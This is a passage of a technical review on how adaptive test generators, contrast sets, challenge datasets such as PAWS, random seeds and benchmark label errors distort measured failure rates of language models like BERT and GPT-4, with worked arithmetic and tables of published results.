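A test generator that learns where a model fails will write more of its tests there. The share *w* of each kind of input in the weighted sum for the overall error rate then depends on the model's failure rate *f* on that kind. Suppose a generator can write 100 constructions, and a model fails 80% of tests on five of them and 4% on the rest. If the generator uses all 100 equally, the overall failure rate is 7.8%. If it learns to use the worst five for 90% of its tests, the same model's failure rate is 72.4%.

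One of the strongest recent generators works like this. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start from benchmark questions and build a tree in which each new question branches off an earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes the questions and works out the reference answers, with the help of web search and a program that runs code. It also judges the tested model's answers. Some branches move to new topics, while others make small changes to a question, such as substituting a different name. To decide which question to branch from next, the program gives each candidate a score:

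> *E*/*N* + β√(log *M* / *N*)

*N* is the number of times the search has passed through this question, *E* is the number of failures that resulted, and *M* is the number of times the search has passed through the question's parent. The first term favours branches that have produced failures, the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant β sets the balance between them.

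Huang and colleagues compared their method with two others on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5.2 writing the questions in every case. These are the shares of generated questions that the model got wrong:

| Benchmark supplying the starting questions | PAIR | AutoDetect | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 35% | 45% | 75% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% | 46% | 90% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 46% | 67% | 86% |
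| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 44% | 38% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 40% | 56% | 78% |

On programming, the same model has an error rate of 38%, 46% or 90%, depending on the search method. Figures can also differ widely within one method. PAIR keeps revising a question until the model fails. On programming, about 95% of these attempts eventually produced a failure, although the model got only 38% of the individual questions wrong. Searching deeper with ProbeLLM also raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks.

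The better argument for such a search is that it finds different failures. Huang and colleagues grouped failures by the content of the question and the type of error. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 240 failures from the benchmarks formed 4 groups, while about 240 from ProbeLLM formed 19. Some of the extra groups may reflect new topics more than new defects, because the search is designed to change topic.

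Searching for many kinds of failure can reduce the total number found. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports that, in tests of five applications, a search for variety found more types of failure in each application but fewer failures in total.

Bowman's warning about ranking models on one model's mistakes applies to these searches too. Ribeiro and Lundberg took a set of immigration tests that Microsoft's sentiment service had failed and ran them on Google's, which passed them all. One more round of suggestions aimed at Google's service turned up new failures, such as labelling "I am an immigrant myself" as negative. A fair comparison would require searching equally hard for failures in each service.

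### Searches also find wrong labels

A search for failures tends to collect mislabelled cases, as AutoTestForge's votes do. Suppose 5% of 1,000 two-label cases have the wrong expected answer, and a model misclassifies 8% of all texts. The model will really fail 76 of the 950 correctly labelled cases, and will seem to fail 46 of the 50 mislabelled ones because it classifies those 46 correctly. So 38% of the reported failures are false alarms. If the model misclassified only 2% of texts, the share would rise to 72%.

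AdaTest deals with this by having a person read the top suggestions. In one session, GPT-3 generated a test in which "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, and the user rejected it. ProbeLLM relies on reference answers that a tool can check, which works better for factual questions and programs than for opinions about a film.

Tools that only compare a model's answers before and after an edit have no such safeguard when the edit changes the meaning. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 rules of this kind to three language models, including GPT-4, in about 560,000 tests and found an average failure rate of 18%. They checked 937 reported failures by hand and found only around 60% to be real, which would put the true rate nearer 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software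 and lists SST-2 among the sources of test texts, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task. A failure rate averaged over all the rules therefore combines reliable tests with tests whose reported failures are mostly false.

### Benchmark scores after a repair

Ribeiro and Lundberg also used AdaTest to repair models. After fine-tuning a model on the failures, the user runs the search again to find mistakes that the repair introduced, because a model often learns too simple a rule. For instance, one sentiment model had labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on those statements, it wrongly labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The user then adds tests for the new mistake and repeats the process.

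They tried this on RoBERTa-large models trained on QQP and on a three-label version of SST. For each task, they repaired the model's failures on six topics, using either CheckList cases or AdaTest's repeated search. They then measured accuracy on the benchmarks and on two harder outside datasets: PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning, and DynaSent, a sentiment dataset.

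| Repair data | QQP validation | PAWS | SST validation | DynaSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 44.4% | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| CheckList | 91.0% | 32.9% | 76.3% | 63.0% |
| AdaTest | 91.1% | 53.8% | 75.8% | 67.0% |

The two repaired models differ by 0.1 points on QQP but by 21 points on PAWS. QQP scores reflected neither the damage from one repair nor the benefit of the other, and would have given a developer a slight reason to prefer the unrepaired model. The benefit seems to come from repeating the search, because models trained only on AdaTest's first round of tests also tended to get worse on other topics.

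The researchers also checked AdaTest on more ordinary text, working with a team at a large software company whose model picks out sentences in emails and meeting notes that assign someone a task. The team had already tested the model with CheckList and written extra training data with GPT-3. One member then spent about three hours repairing the model with AdaTest. The researchers collected and labelled two new datasets from sources the team hadn't used for training. On the first, F1 was 51.4 for the original model, 65.6 with the team's GPT-3 data and 77.3 with the AdaTest data. Results on the second were similar. Gains this large on text collected independently of AdaTest's search suggest that many of the failures it found were of kinds that also occur in ordinary messages.

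## Small edits to benchmark items and challenge datasets

When BERT fails on a template sentence containing a negation, the cause may be the negation, the odd construction or the unfamiliar subject. Making a small edit to a benchmark item rules out most explanations other than the edit itself. Suppose a model labels a film review correctly, then mislabels it after someone changes three words. The two versions have the same topic, style and length, so the changed words must have caused the error. The result counts as a failure only if the edited text still reads naturally and people agree on its correct label.

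Small edits to benchmark items are good at exposing shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answer on most items without requiring the skill the task is supposed to measure.

### Word overlap in QQP

In QQP, one shortcut is to call two questions duplicates whenever they share most of their words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 QQP pairs with the same words in a different order, and about 80% of those were duplicates. A model that ignores word order would get about 200 of these pairs wrong in a dataset of 404,290, which adds 0.05 percentage points to its error rate. That is about the size of the chance variation in a QQP test score. With so few of these pairs, training on QQP does little to teach a model word order, and ignoring word order barely lowers its test score.

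PAWS, the dataset that Ribeiro and Lundberg later used to check their repairs, contains question pairs on which this shortcut often fails. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" use the same words but ask different things. To make such pairs, Zhang and colleagues labelled each word in a question by its type, such as adjective or place name. A program then swapped words of the same type, searching for the version that a language model scored as most natural. They kept that version only if it scored nearly as well as the original, which happened for about 3% of the questions. Annotators corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five people judged whether each remaining pair had the same meaning. The final dataset includes only pairs on which at least four agreed.

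Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning, so the researchers needed another source of true paraphrases. They used back-translation, translating sentences into German and back into English with software, which often moves phrases around. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" might come back with the date at the front. About 95% of these pairs were paraphrases. The software translated Quora questions badly, so the researchers used it only for a second part of PAWS, based on Wikipedia. The Quora part contains only swapped pairs, 31% of which are paraphrases.

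"PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling" trains several models on QQP and tests them on 677 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, then retrains them with 11,988 other PAWS pairs added to the training data.

| Model | Held-out error on QQP | Failure rate on PAWS | Failure rate after PAWS training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs only | 16.8% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| BiLSTM (encodes each question separately) | 13.7% | 65.2% | 42.4% |
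| DIIN (compares words across questions) | 10.8% | 67.2% | 16.2% |
| BERT | 9.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

A program that always answered "duplicate" would fail about 69% of the pairs, so BERT's 66.5% failure rate suggests that it does nearly the same when two questions contain the same words. The rate also depends on the mix of pairs. Always answering "duplicate" would fail 50% of a balanced set and only 20% of the same-word pairs already in QQP. Nobody knows how common such pairs are among the questions Quora has to compare, so we can't estimate from the 66.5% how often BERT would merge the wrong ones.

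Mislabelled pairs can't explain much of the failure rate, since individual annotators matched the majority 95.8% of the time on the pairs that Zhang and colleagues kept. The last column also suggests a gap in QQP's training data. After training on the added examples, BERT's failure rate fell by more than 50 points, while its error rate on QQP stayed at 9.5%. The simplest model, which has almost no information about word order, learned next to nothing from the same examples.

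Zhang and colleagues checked whether the improvement carried over between sources by training DIIN on the Wikipedia pairs and testing it on the Quora pairs. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks true paraphrases above other pairs, rose from 32.4 to 58.5. It reached 77.8 when the extra training pairs came from Quora. More than half of the gain therefore carried over, which is encouraging, although the same swapping program generated many of the pairs in both sources.

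Larger models still depend on the shortcut. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters on a range of tasks. Among the models that were at least 85% accurate on QQP, the highest accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS was 50.9%, from a model that was about 93% accurate on QQP. Always answering "not a duplicate" would have scored about 69% on that set.

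### Contrast sets

PAWS targets one shortcut that its creators already had in mind. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) proposes a broader method. Experts on a dataset list the phenomena it is meant to cover, pick some test items, and make small edits by hand that usually change the correct label. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

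One of their examples is a negative IMDb film review that calls the premise "promising" but says the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the premise is perfect, the gags are hilarious and the film creates a deep connection. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so an expert could produce 1,000 in about a week.

Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the edits would then drift towards that model's weaknesses. Their method therefore doesn't inflate failure rates the way AutoTestForge's votes or a search for failures does. They also ask editors to stay close to the phenomena in the original test set, so a contrast set is mainly evidence about whether a benchmark understates failures on the kinds of input it already contains.

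Contrast sets measure a model's *consistency*, the share of sets in which it gets every item right, including the original. A model can have high accuracy on single items but low consistency. Suppose a model gets 90% of items right, and each set has an original and four edits. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all five items right in about 59% of sets (0.9⁵). Consistency would be 90% if the mistakes filled whole sets, and 50% if no set contained more than one mistake. It therefore depends on set size and on how the mistakes cluster, so comparing it between datasets is risky.

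The table gives results for three of the ten datasets. The human participants were the researchers themselves, who were tested on at least 100 items that others had edited.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits | Consistency | People, originals / edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment) | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 94.3% / 93.9% |
| PERSPECTRUM (does a statement support a claim?) | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 91.5% / 90.3% |
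| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% | – |

BERT's error rate was 6.2% on the original IMDb reviews and 15.8% on the edited ones, while people's rose only from 5.7% to 6.1%. The edited reviews were therefore not much harder or more ambiguous for people, and the benchmark seems to understate how often BERT misreads a review.

Each IMDb set has one original review and one edited version with the opposite label. BERT's error rates on the two versions add up to 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.2% of sets it fails, so it hardly ever gets both versions wrong. In nearly every failed set, it must be giving both versions the same label, even though the edit reversed the meaning.

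BoolQ's sets are larger, averaging almost five edits each. If RoBERTa's mistakes were independent, its consistency would be about 17%, far below the actual 59%. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in particular sets, much as failures on template tests cluster by template. With only 70 sets, the 59% has a standard error of about 6 points.

The most striking gap came from a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, that is about 96% accurate on a standard English benchmark. Gardner and colleagues took sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and changed the ending to "with great urgency", so that the last phrase describes the demanding instead of the talks. The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 sets. It almost always attached the phrase to the same word, whatever the phrase said. Few sentences in an ordinary test set depend on this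 choice for any particular combination of words, so the researchers doubt that standard evaluation would have found the problem.

A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one because an expert can write only a few of the possible edits to a review, and a model that handles those few correctly may still fail on others. Gardner and colleagues make this point about contrast sets and say it applies equally to challenge sets and the original benchmarks.

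### Why sentiment models seem to do better

Gupta and colleagues found that accuracy dropped far more for paraphrase than for sentiment. The best sentiment model was 95.7% accurate on Gardner and colleagues' edited IMDb reviews, 0.3 points below its benchmark accuracy. On C-IMDB, another set of edited reviews, the best model scored 94.5%, a drop of 2.1 points. The corresponding drop for paraphrase, measured on PAWS, was 42.2 points.

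These are the best results among many models, so if the best model fails on PAWS, all the others do too. But one model's success on edited reviews doesn't mean that a typical sentiment model would do well on them. BERT's error rate more than doubled on the same reviews in Gardner and colleagues' experiment.

The type of edit may also explain part of the difference. The edited review in the earlier example contains "perfect", "hilarious" and "deep connection", so a model that only adds up positive and negative words would still label it correctly. In PAWS, the two questions contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order cannot tell them apart. The sentiment result is therefore compatible with BERT's failures on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where adding up the words gives the wrong answer. Testing whether a sentiment model handles negation requires edits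 that change the meaning but keep most of the emotive words.

Gupta and colleagues also tried contrast sets on Flan-T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that can follow written instructions. Of Gardner and colleagues' datasets, they used only ones with examples in the model's training data. They gave it an instruction and eight worked examples for each task. On every dataset, its consistency was well below its accuracy on the original items, and it was low in absolute terms on all but IMDb. Asking it to write out its reasoning before answering didn't raise its consistency on any dataset. Two newer models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, were less consistent on average.

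Any model that makes mistakes will have some gap between accuracy and consistency, because getting a whole set right is harder than getting one item right. People with the accuracies in the table would get only between 88% and 94% of the IMDb sets right. A comparison with the models from 2020 is more informative. Flan-T5 was more accurate than those models on almost every task, but on BoolQ and DROP (a dataset of questions that require arithmetic and counting), consistency did not improve as much as accuracy.

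### Which edits change the most predictions

Contrast sets mix many kinds of edit, whereas *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 types separately, from misspellings to changes of dialect, on six tasks, including SST-2. GPT-4o wrote the edits. Crowd workers rejected edits that were not fluent or did not follow the instructions, then labelled the remaining sentences without seeing the original labels. The researchers also removed sentences that the workers called neutral, since such sentences had inflated BERT's failure rate on CheckList's sentiment suite. About 100 edited sentences remained for each type.

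Their measure, *unrobustness*, is the share of pairs in which a model gets one version right and the other wrong. It also counts cases in which the edit turns a wrong answer into a right one, so it is not a failure rate. These are some of the results for SST-2:

| Edit | BERT | T5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | GPT-5 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 22.9% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 19.1% |
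| Added word or phrase expressing an opinion | 19.0% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Active voice changed to passive | 9.0% | 9.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Casual style | 9.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Misspelling | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Punctuation | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

BERT and T5 were fine-tuned on SST-2, while the other three models in the table received only a written instruction. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent changes disrupt models more than corrupted text does, and that negation disrupts them most. Averaging their results over all six tasks gives an unrobustness of about 20% for negation and 4% for misspellings.

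Comparing negation with misspellings is not quite fair, because negation reversed the correct answer in 53% of the SST-2 sentences, while a misspelling normally does not change it. A model that ignored every edit would score a perfect 0% on misspellings and 53% on negation. Even BERT does much better than that on negation, so it often responds correctly to an inserted "not". Passive voice and casual style are fairer comparisons with misspellings, since they should not change the answer either. They still changed more results than misspellings did, but only by a few points. With 100 sentences, a figure of 5% for one model has a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%.

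Disputed labels may also affect the negation figures for newer models. All five large language models tested scored between 15.6% and 17.7%. They may share a weakness, but some sentences may have no clear answer. The annotators' agreement on the negated sentences was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their instructions described the sentiment of the SST-2 sentence about the depression-era gangster movie as "a bit vague", before telling them to label it negative.

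Corrupted text matters more in some tasks than in others. In FLUKE, by Otmakhova and colleagues, changing capital letters had little effect on sentiment analysis but disrupted most models at finding names in text. FLUKE did not test QQP, where swapped letters changed some of BERT's answers in CheckList's tests. The SST-2 results therefore do not show that misspellings are harmless in paraphrase detection.

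### Equal benchmark scores, different random seeds

If a benchmark does not reveal a defect, two models with the same score may have it to very different degrees. The cleanest way to check this is to train the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed. In fine-tuning, the seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small output layer.

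McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the inference benchmark MNLI, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on it. On HANS, the template-based challenge set, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that defeat the word-overlap shortcut by swapping the subject and object.

No one could have predicted that range from the benchmark scores. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of BERT's parameters fit the training data about equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. Some of those settings rely almost completely on word overlap, and others much less. However, results were reasonably stable on the other five of HANS's six main categories.

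*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) extended the experiment to pretraining. Its researchers pretrained a larger BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. The 100 resulting models again scored within about a point of each other on MNLI but varied much more on most of the challenge sets. Part of this variation came from the pretraining seed rather than from fine-tuning.

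The researchers also ranked the 100 models by benchmark accuracy and by accuracy on each challenge set, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.07 for HANS, between 0.09 and 0.17 for sentences with a distracting negation, and about 0.4 for misspellings. Low correlations are expected when models are this close on the benchmark, because much of the difference between their scores is noise. Benchmark accuracy may still be informative when comparing a weak model with a much stronger one. But a developer who trains several copies and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has little assurance of getting the one with the fewest hidden defects.

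These experiments also limit what we can conclude about a type of model from a single failure rate. For example, XLNet's 28-point lead over ALBERT on CheckList may be partly due to the random seeds used to train those copies, and a new pair might have a larger or smaller gap.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found similar variation on QQP. They fine-tuned BERT with different seeds, took two copies at a time and blended their parameters in varying proportions. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the two copies' parameters, a blend is

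> *α θ*₁ + (1 − *α*) *θ*₂

with *α* between 0 and 1. They then measured each blend's loss on ordinary QQP validation pairs. Loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and it is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct labels.

For some combinations, every blend did about as well as the original copies, but for others, the blends in the middle did clearly worse. The copies formed distinct clusters on this basis, and a copy's cluster strongly predicted its accuracy on PAWS. Ordinary QQP pairs can therefore help identify which copies ignore word order, but only through this comparison of parameters. Longer training wouldn't necessarily help the worse copies, because those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued.

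On MRPC, the seed can affect the benchmark score itself. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, mostly because the test set is small. With an unlimited supply of similar pairs, the estimated standard deviation would be only 0.21 points, so the runs produced models that were almost equally good at the benchmark task. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs produced models that did differ in quality, and their MRPC scores could easily differ by several points.

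## Human checks of reported failures and of benchmark labels

When a model's answer differs from the expected one, either may be wrong. Wrong expected outputs in a targeted test produce false alarms, which raise its failure rate. Wrong labels in a benchmark can push the held-out error rate up or down. People have to reread items from both the test and the benchmark to find out how much of the measured gap between the two rates is real.

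### False alarms among generated tests

*AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) checked failures reported by four test generators. It used five BERT models, each fine-tuned on one dataset: QQP, Yelp reviews, Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and the inference benchmarks SNLI and MNLI. Each generator altered 400 texts from each dataset, making 8,000 test cases in total. Three of the generators are adversarial attacks that replace words, and the fourth applies some of CheckList's ready-made edits, such as expanding a contraction or changing a name. All four assume the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged.

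The models failed 3,262 of the cases, or 40.8%. The researchers drew 100 of these reported failures from each dataset and had three people label each text. In 44% of the 500 reports, the people's label differed from the expected output, so the report was a false alarm. For example, one edit changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" in a film review. A model that then answers *positive* is right, but the test counts that answer as a failure.

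If *a* is the share of reports that are false alarms, the corrected failure rate is the reported rate times (1 − *a*):

> 40.8% × (1 − 0.44) = 22.8%

That is about 1,827 real failures among the 8,000 cases. The paper gives 1,435, but that is the number of false alarms (44% of 3,262). Allowing for sampling error on 500 reports, the corrected rate is between roughly 21% and 25%, assuming the five datasets contributed about equally to the reports.

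The correction removes false alarms but can't add failures that the tests missed. If an edit reverses the meaning of a review and the model keeps its old answer, the test records a pass although the model is wrong. Huang, He and colleagues sampled only reported failures, so nobody knows how many such passes there were.

They also asked how natural each text was and whether it kept the original meaning. Only 15% of the sampled reports met both standards, which would be about 6% of all 8,000 cases. Requiring both is too strict for deciding whether a model was wrong. Changing "at home" to "at the cinema" in a review alters the meaning but not the sentiment, so a changed prediction is still an error. Naturalness matters more for predicting what users will experience, and 57% of the reports did not meet that standard.

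The 44% figure covers edits made by software, so it shouldn't be applied to CheckList's hand-written templates, whose correct labels are usually obvious. It is more relevant to AutoTestForge, whose software-edited sentences often scored low for text quality. If 44% of the failures on AutoTestForge's sentiment suites were false alarms, the average failure rate on those suites would drop from 30.9% to 17.3%, which is still more than twice the same models' 7.0% error rate on SST-2. The two rates would be equal only if 77% of the reported failures were false alarms.

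AEON is also the name of the researchers' program for filtering out bad cases. To judge whether an edit changed the meaning, it uses BERT to compare both the words around each edit and the two whole texts, because comparing only whole texts can miss a changed word and comparing only single words can miss the context. For example, an attack changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a QQP question about a phone, because the two words are synonyms in a legal context. To judge naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and uses BERT to estimate how probable it is.

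This filter cut the false-alarm rate from 44.0% to 26.2%, so more than a quarter of the remaining reports were still wrong. Filtering also helped when the researchers used failed cases to retrain a sentiment model. Adding a few randomly chosen cases improved the model's accuracy, but adding more made it worse. Cases that AEON ranked highly gave better accuracy than random ones at every amount tried. People review the tests that AdaTest suggests, which avoids much of the false-alarm problem.

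### Attacks that people have validated

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test set from attacks on five GLUE tasks, including SST-2 and QQP. They altered texts from the validation data to attack BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models. Automatic filters kept an attack only if it fooled all three models and stayed close to the original text. Attacks on individual words could change at most 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, which entered the set only if at least four of them chose the original label.

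The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which an attack finds an edit that makes the model wrong. Filtering reduced the average rate across eight attack methods from 63.5% to 6.5% on SST-2, and from 42.3% to 2.0% on QQP. It discarded an average of 85.8% of successful attacks on SST-2 and 96.1% on QQP. On QQP, attacks that insert typing errors survived filtering best, still succeeding on 5.9% of texts.

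According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of attacks were lost because they changed the meaning or confused annotators, but the paper's own breakdown doesn't support this. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the attacks, mostly before any person saw them. These filters discard attacks that fool BERT but not RoBERTa, even though such attacks reveal real failures of BERT. Of the attacks that reached crowd workers, 30% to 40% were rejected because too few workers agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% because the workers agreed on a different label. Only the attacks given a different label are clear false alarms, and those without enough agreement may have no clear answer.

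Wang, Xu and colleagues then tested newly fine-tuned models on the finished set. These are the failure rates, with the disagreement rate of a single annotator for comparison:

| | SST-2 version | QQP version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| DeBERTa (large) | 42.1% | 39.6% |
| T5 (large) | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| ALBERT (extra-extra-large) | 33.2% | 43.6% |
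| One annotator, against the majority | 13% | 11% |

BERT does worse than guessing, which would fail about half the cases. This is possible because the set includes attacks chosen for having already fooled another BERT. Human validation corrects the labels but not this selection, so Bowman's objection to test sets made of failures still applies. DeBERTa, T5 and ALBERT were not used in the search and still failed a third or more of the cases, so the weaknesses are at least common to many models. The 6.5% and 2.0% figures are better estimates of the frequency of valid attacks than the table, though they are too low for any one model because attacks had to fool all three models used in the search.

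The annotators' figures look more reassuring than they should. Since at least four of five workers had to agree, a randomly chosen worker can disagree with the majority on at most about 20% of the validated texts, however confusing the original attacks were. The workers also didn't check about a third of the 1,420 SST-2 cases. These are template tests or texts with an irrelevant addition, such as a random web address, and the researchers considered them valid without another review.

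Gupta and colleagues argue that the usual success rate exaggerates how well attacks work. Under their alternative measure, an attack succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

- the model's answer becomes wrong
- the correct answer stays the same
- a detector trained to recognise attacks does not flag the text

They tried five attacks on 19 fine-tuned models, using 100 texts each from MNLI and a news-topic dataset. In the most extreme case they report, the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that substitutes similar words, fell from 94.9% to 6% against GPT2-XL on MNLI.

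That drop combines the effects of removing edits that changed the correct label and of using a detector. For three of the five attacks, the edits changed the correct label in about 40% of MNLI cases. If TextFooler's edits did so at that rate, removing them would still leave a success rate of about 55%. The detector, which the researchers had trained on TextFooler's output, must account for most of the remaining fall. A detector may protect a company from attackers, but the model behind it still misreads the text, so the 40% is the relevant figure for judging whether tests exaggerate a model's defects.

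The 40% figure is also uncertain, because Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether labels had changed and estimated that it was wrong 10% to 20% of the time. If GPT-4 was as likely to miss a changed label as to flag an unchanged one, the true share would be between about 33% and 38%. On the news texts, edits changed 11% to 32% of the labels. Replacing a few words seems less likely to change a story's topic than to change the logical relation between two sentences.

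### How wrong labels distort a benchmark score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with two possible labels, and 50 of the items are labelled wrongly. Models A and B each misclassify 4% of the 950 correctly labelled items. Model A gives the correct answer on 48 of the 50 mislabelled items. Model B learned from training data with the same kinds of mistake, and gives the labellers' wrong answer on 40 of the 50.

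| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 950 correctly labelled items | 38 | 38 |
| Right answers that the benchmark counts as errors | 48 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that the benchmark counts as right | 2 | 40 |
| **Measured error rate** | **8.6%** | **4.8%** |
| **True error rate** | **4.0%** | **7.8%** |

On the benchmark, A's error rate is more than double its true rate, and B ranks first even though it makes nearly twice as many mistakes as A. The inflated error rate comes mostly from annotators' random slips, because a model can't learn these from other examples. The wrong ranking comes from annotators' consistent habits, and fine-tuned models are especially exposed to this problem because their training and test labels usually come from the same process.

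In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found signs of both distortions. They took 160 items from each of four datasets, including PAWS, that test whether a model can tell if one text is consistent with another. They ran four language models with four prompts each and combined the results into one label per item. Where this label differed from the original, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either label.

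Human reviewers found that 6.2% of the labels in the PAWS sample were wrong, compared with 8.1% to 21.2% in the other datasets. These errors are far too few to explain failure rates above 60%. The language models had disagreed with 22.5% of the PAWS labels, so they were wrong in most of those cases. The models were more often right when they were confident. Across the four datasets, when they gave a different label a probability above 95%, the original label was wrong over two thirds of the time.

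On the corrected labels, GPT-4's average accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, which was fine-tuned on other items from the same datasets with their original labels, fell from 76% to 73%, and it dropped from second place to eighth out of nine. GPT-4 resembles A in the example and DeBERTa resembles B, although DeBERTa's accuracy fell much less than B's.

Part of GPT-4's gain comes from the study's design. The researchers reviewed only items on which a combination of models that included GPT-4 disagreed with the original label, so every correction moved the labels towards the combined models' answers. They didn't look for mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators. GPT-4o, which wasn't in the combination, improved by nearly as much, but it may share many of GPT-4's mistakes.

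### The labels of SST-2, QQP and MRPC

Relabelling by new workers rarely reversed SST-2's labels. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DynaSent*, had five new workers label each sentence in the validation set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The new labels swapped positive and negative in only seven cases, or 0.8% of the 872 sentences in SST-2's validation set. BERT's error rate of 7.3% means about 64 mistakes on those 872 sentences, so the seven cases could account for at most about a ninth of its errors. For a model with an error rate of 3%, they could account for over a quarter.

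The seven exclude any sentences that the new workers rated neutral or mixed, or could not agree on. Most of the disagreement concerned sentences that the treebank had labelled neutral, many of which Potts and colleagues found to have mixed or disputed sentiment. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences, so its labels are cleaner and its task is easier than sorting the full range of reviews.

Two studies of larger review datasets used models to find suspicious labels and people to check them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) covered Amazon reviews among other data, and *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) covered Amazon and IMDb reviews. In both studies, five workers looked at each suspicious item, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. *Working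 with Label Errors in NLP*, a summary of the second study, estimates that cleaning a small share of test items would raise measured performance by 1% to 2% in many real applications. A change of that size could alter the ranking on a benchmark where models score within a point of each other.

QQP's labels are much more doubtful. In the blind check by Dadashov and colleagues, an independent reviewer disagreed with Quora's label on 16.5% of 200 pairs (95% interval about 11% to 22%). BERT disagrees with Quora's labels on only about 9% of held-out pairs, but it had some 364,000 labelled pairs from which to learn where Quora's labellers drew the line, including any consistent mistakes they made. The 9% therefore measures how well BERT predicts Quora's labels and doesn't show that it understands questions better than the reviewer did. Its error rate by the reviewer's standard could be considerably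 higher.

Automatic labels can distort results even more. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) tests QQP models on a huge number of question pairs, most of them automatically labelled *non-duplicate*. By those labels, the best model was right about only 8.2% of the pairs it called duplicates. The researchers reread 100 of its apparent mistakes and found that the model had been right on 28% of those from a set of closely related pairs and 8% of those from a set of random pairs. Correcting for this would raise its precision from 8.2% to between 16% and 34%, depending on the mix of the two sets, so the model still made many real errors.

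MRPC's labels are hard to call right or wrong because the standard for a paraphrase is so loose. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, applied a stricter rule that paraphrases must convey the same information. They found that 3,016 of the 3,900 pairs that MRPC labels as paraphrases (77%) differed in at least one name, quantity or similar detail. In one pair, both sentences report that a share price rose on the New York Stock Exchange on a Friday, but the gains are $2.11 and $1.63, and only one sentence names the company. This pair looks mislabelled even by the looser standard of Dolan and Brockett's judges.

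Liu and Soh automatically edited 476 of the pairs so that the details matched, and relabelled the rest as non-paraphrases. They report relabelling 2,064, or 53% of the accepted pairs, although 3,016 minus 476 is 2,540, or 65%. Neither percentage estimates the label error rate, because a program applied a rule that the dataset's creators had deliberately rejected, and people did not judge each pair again.

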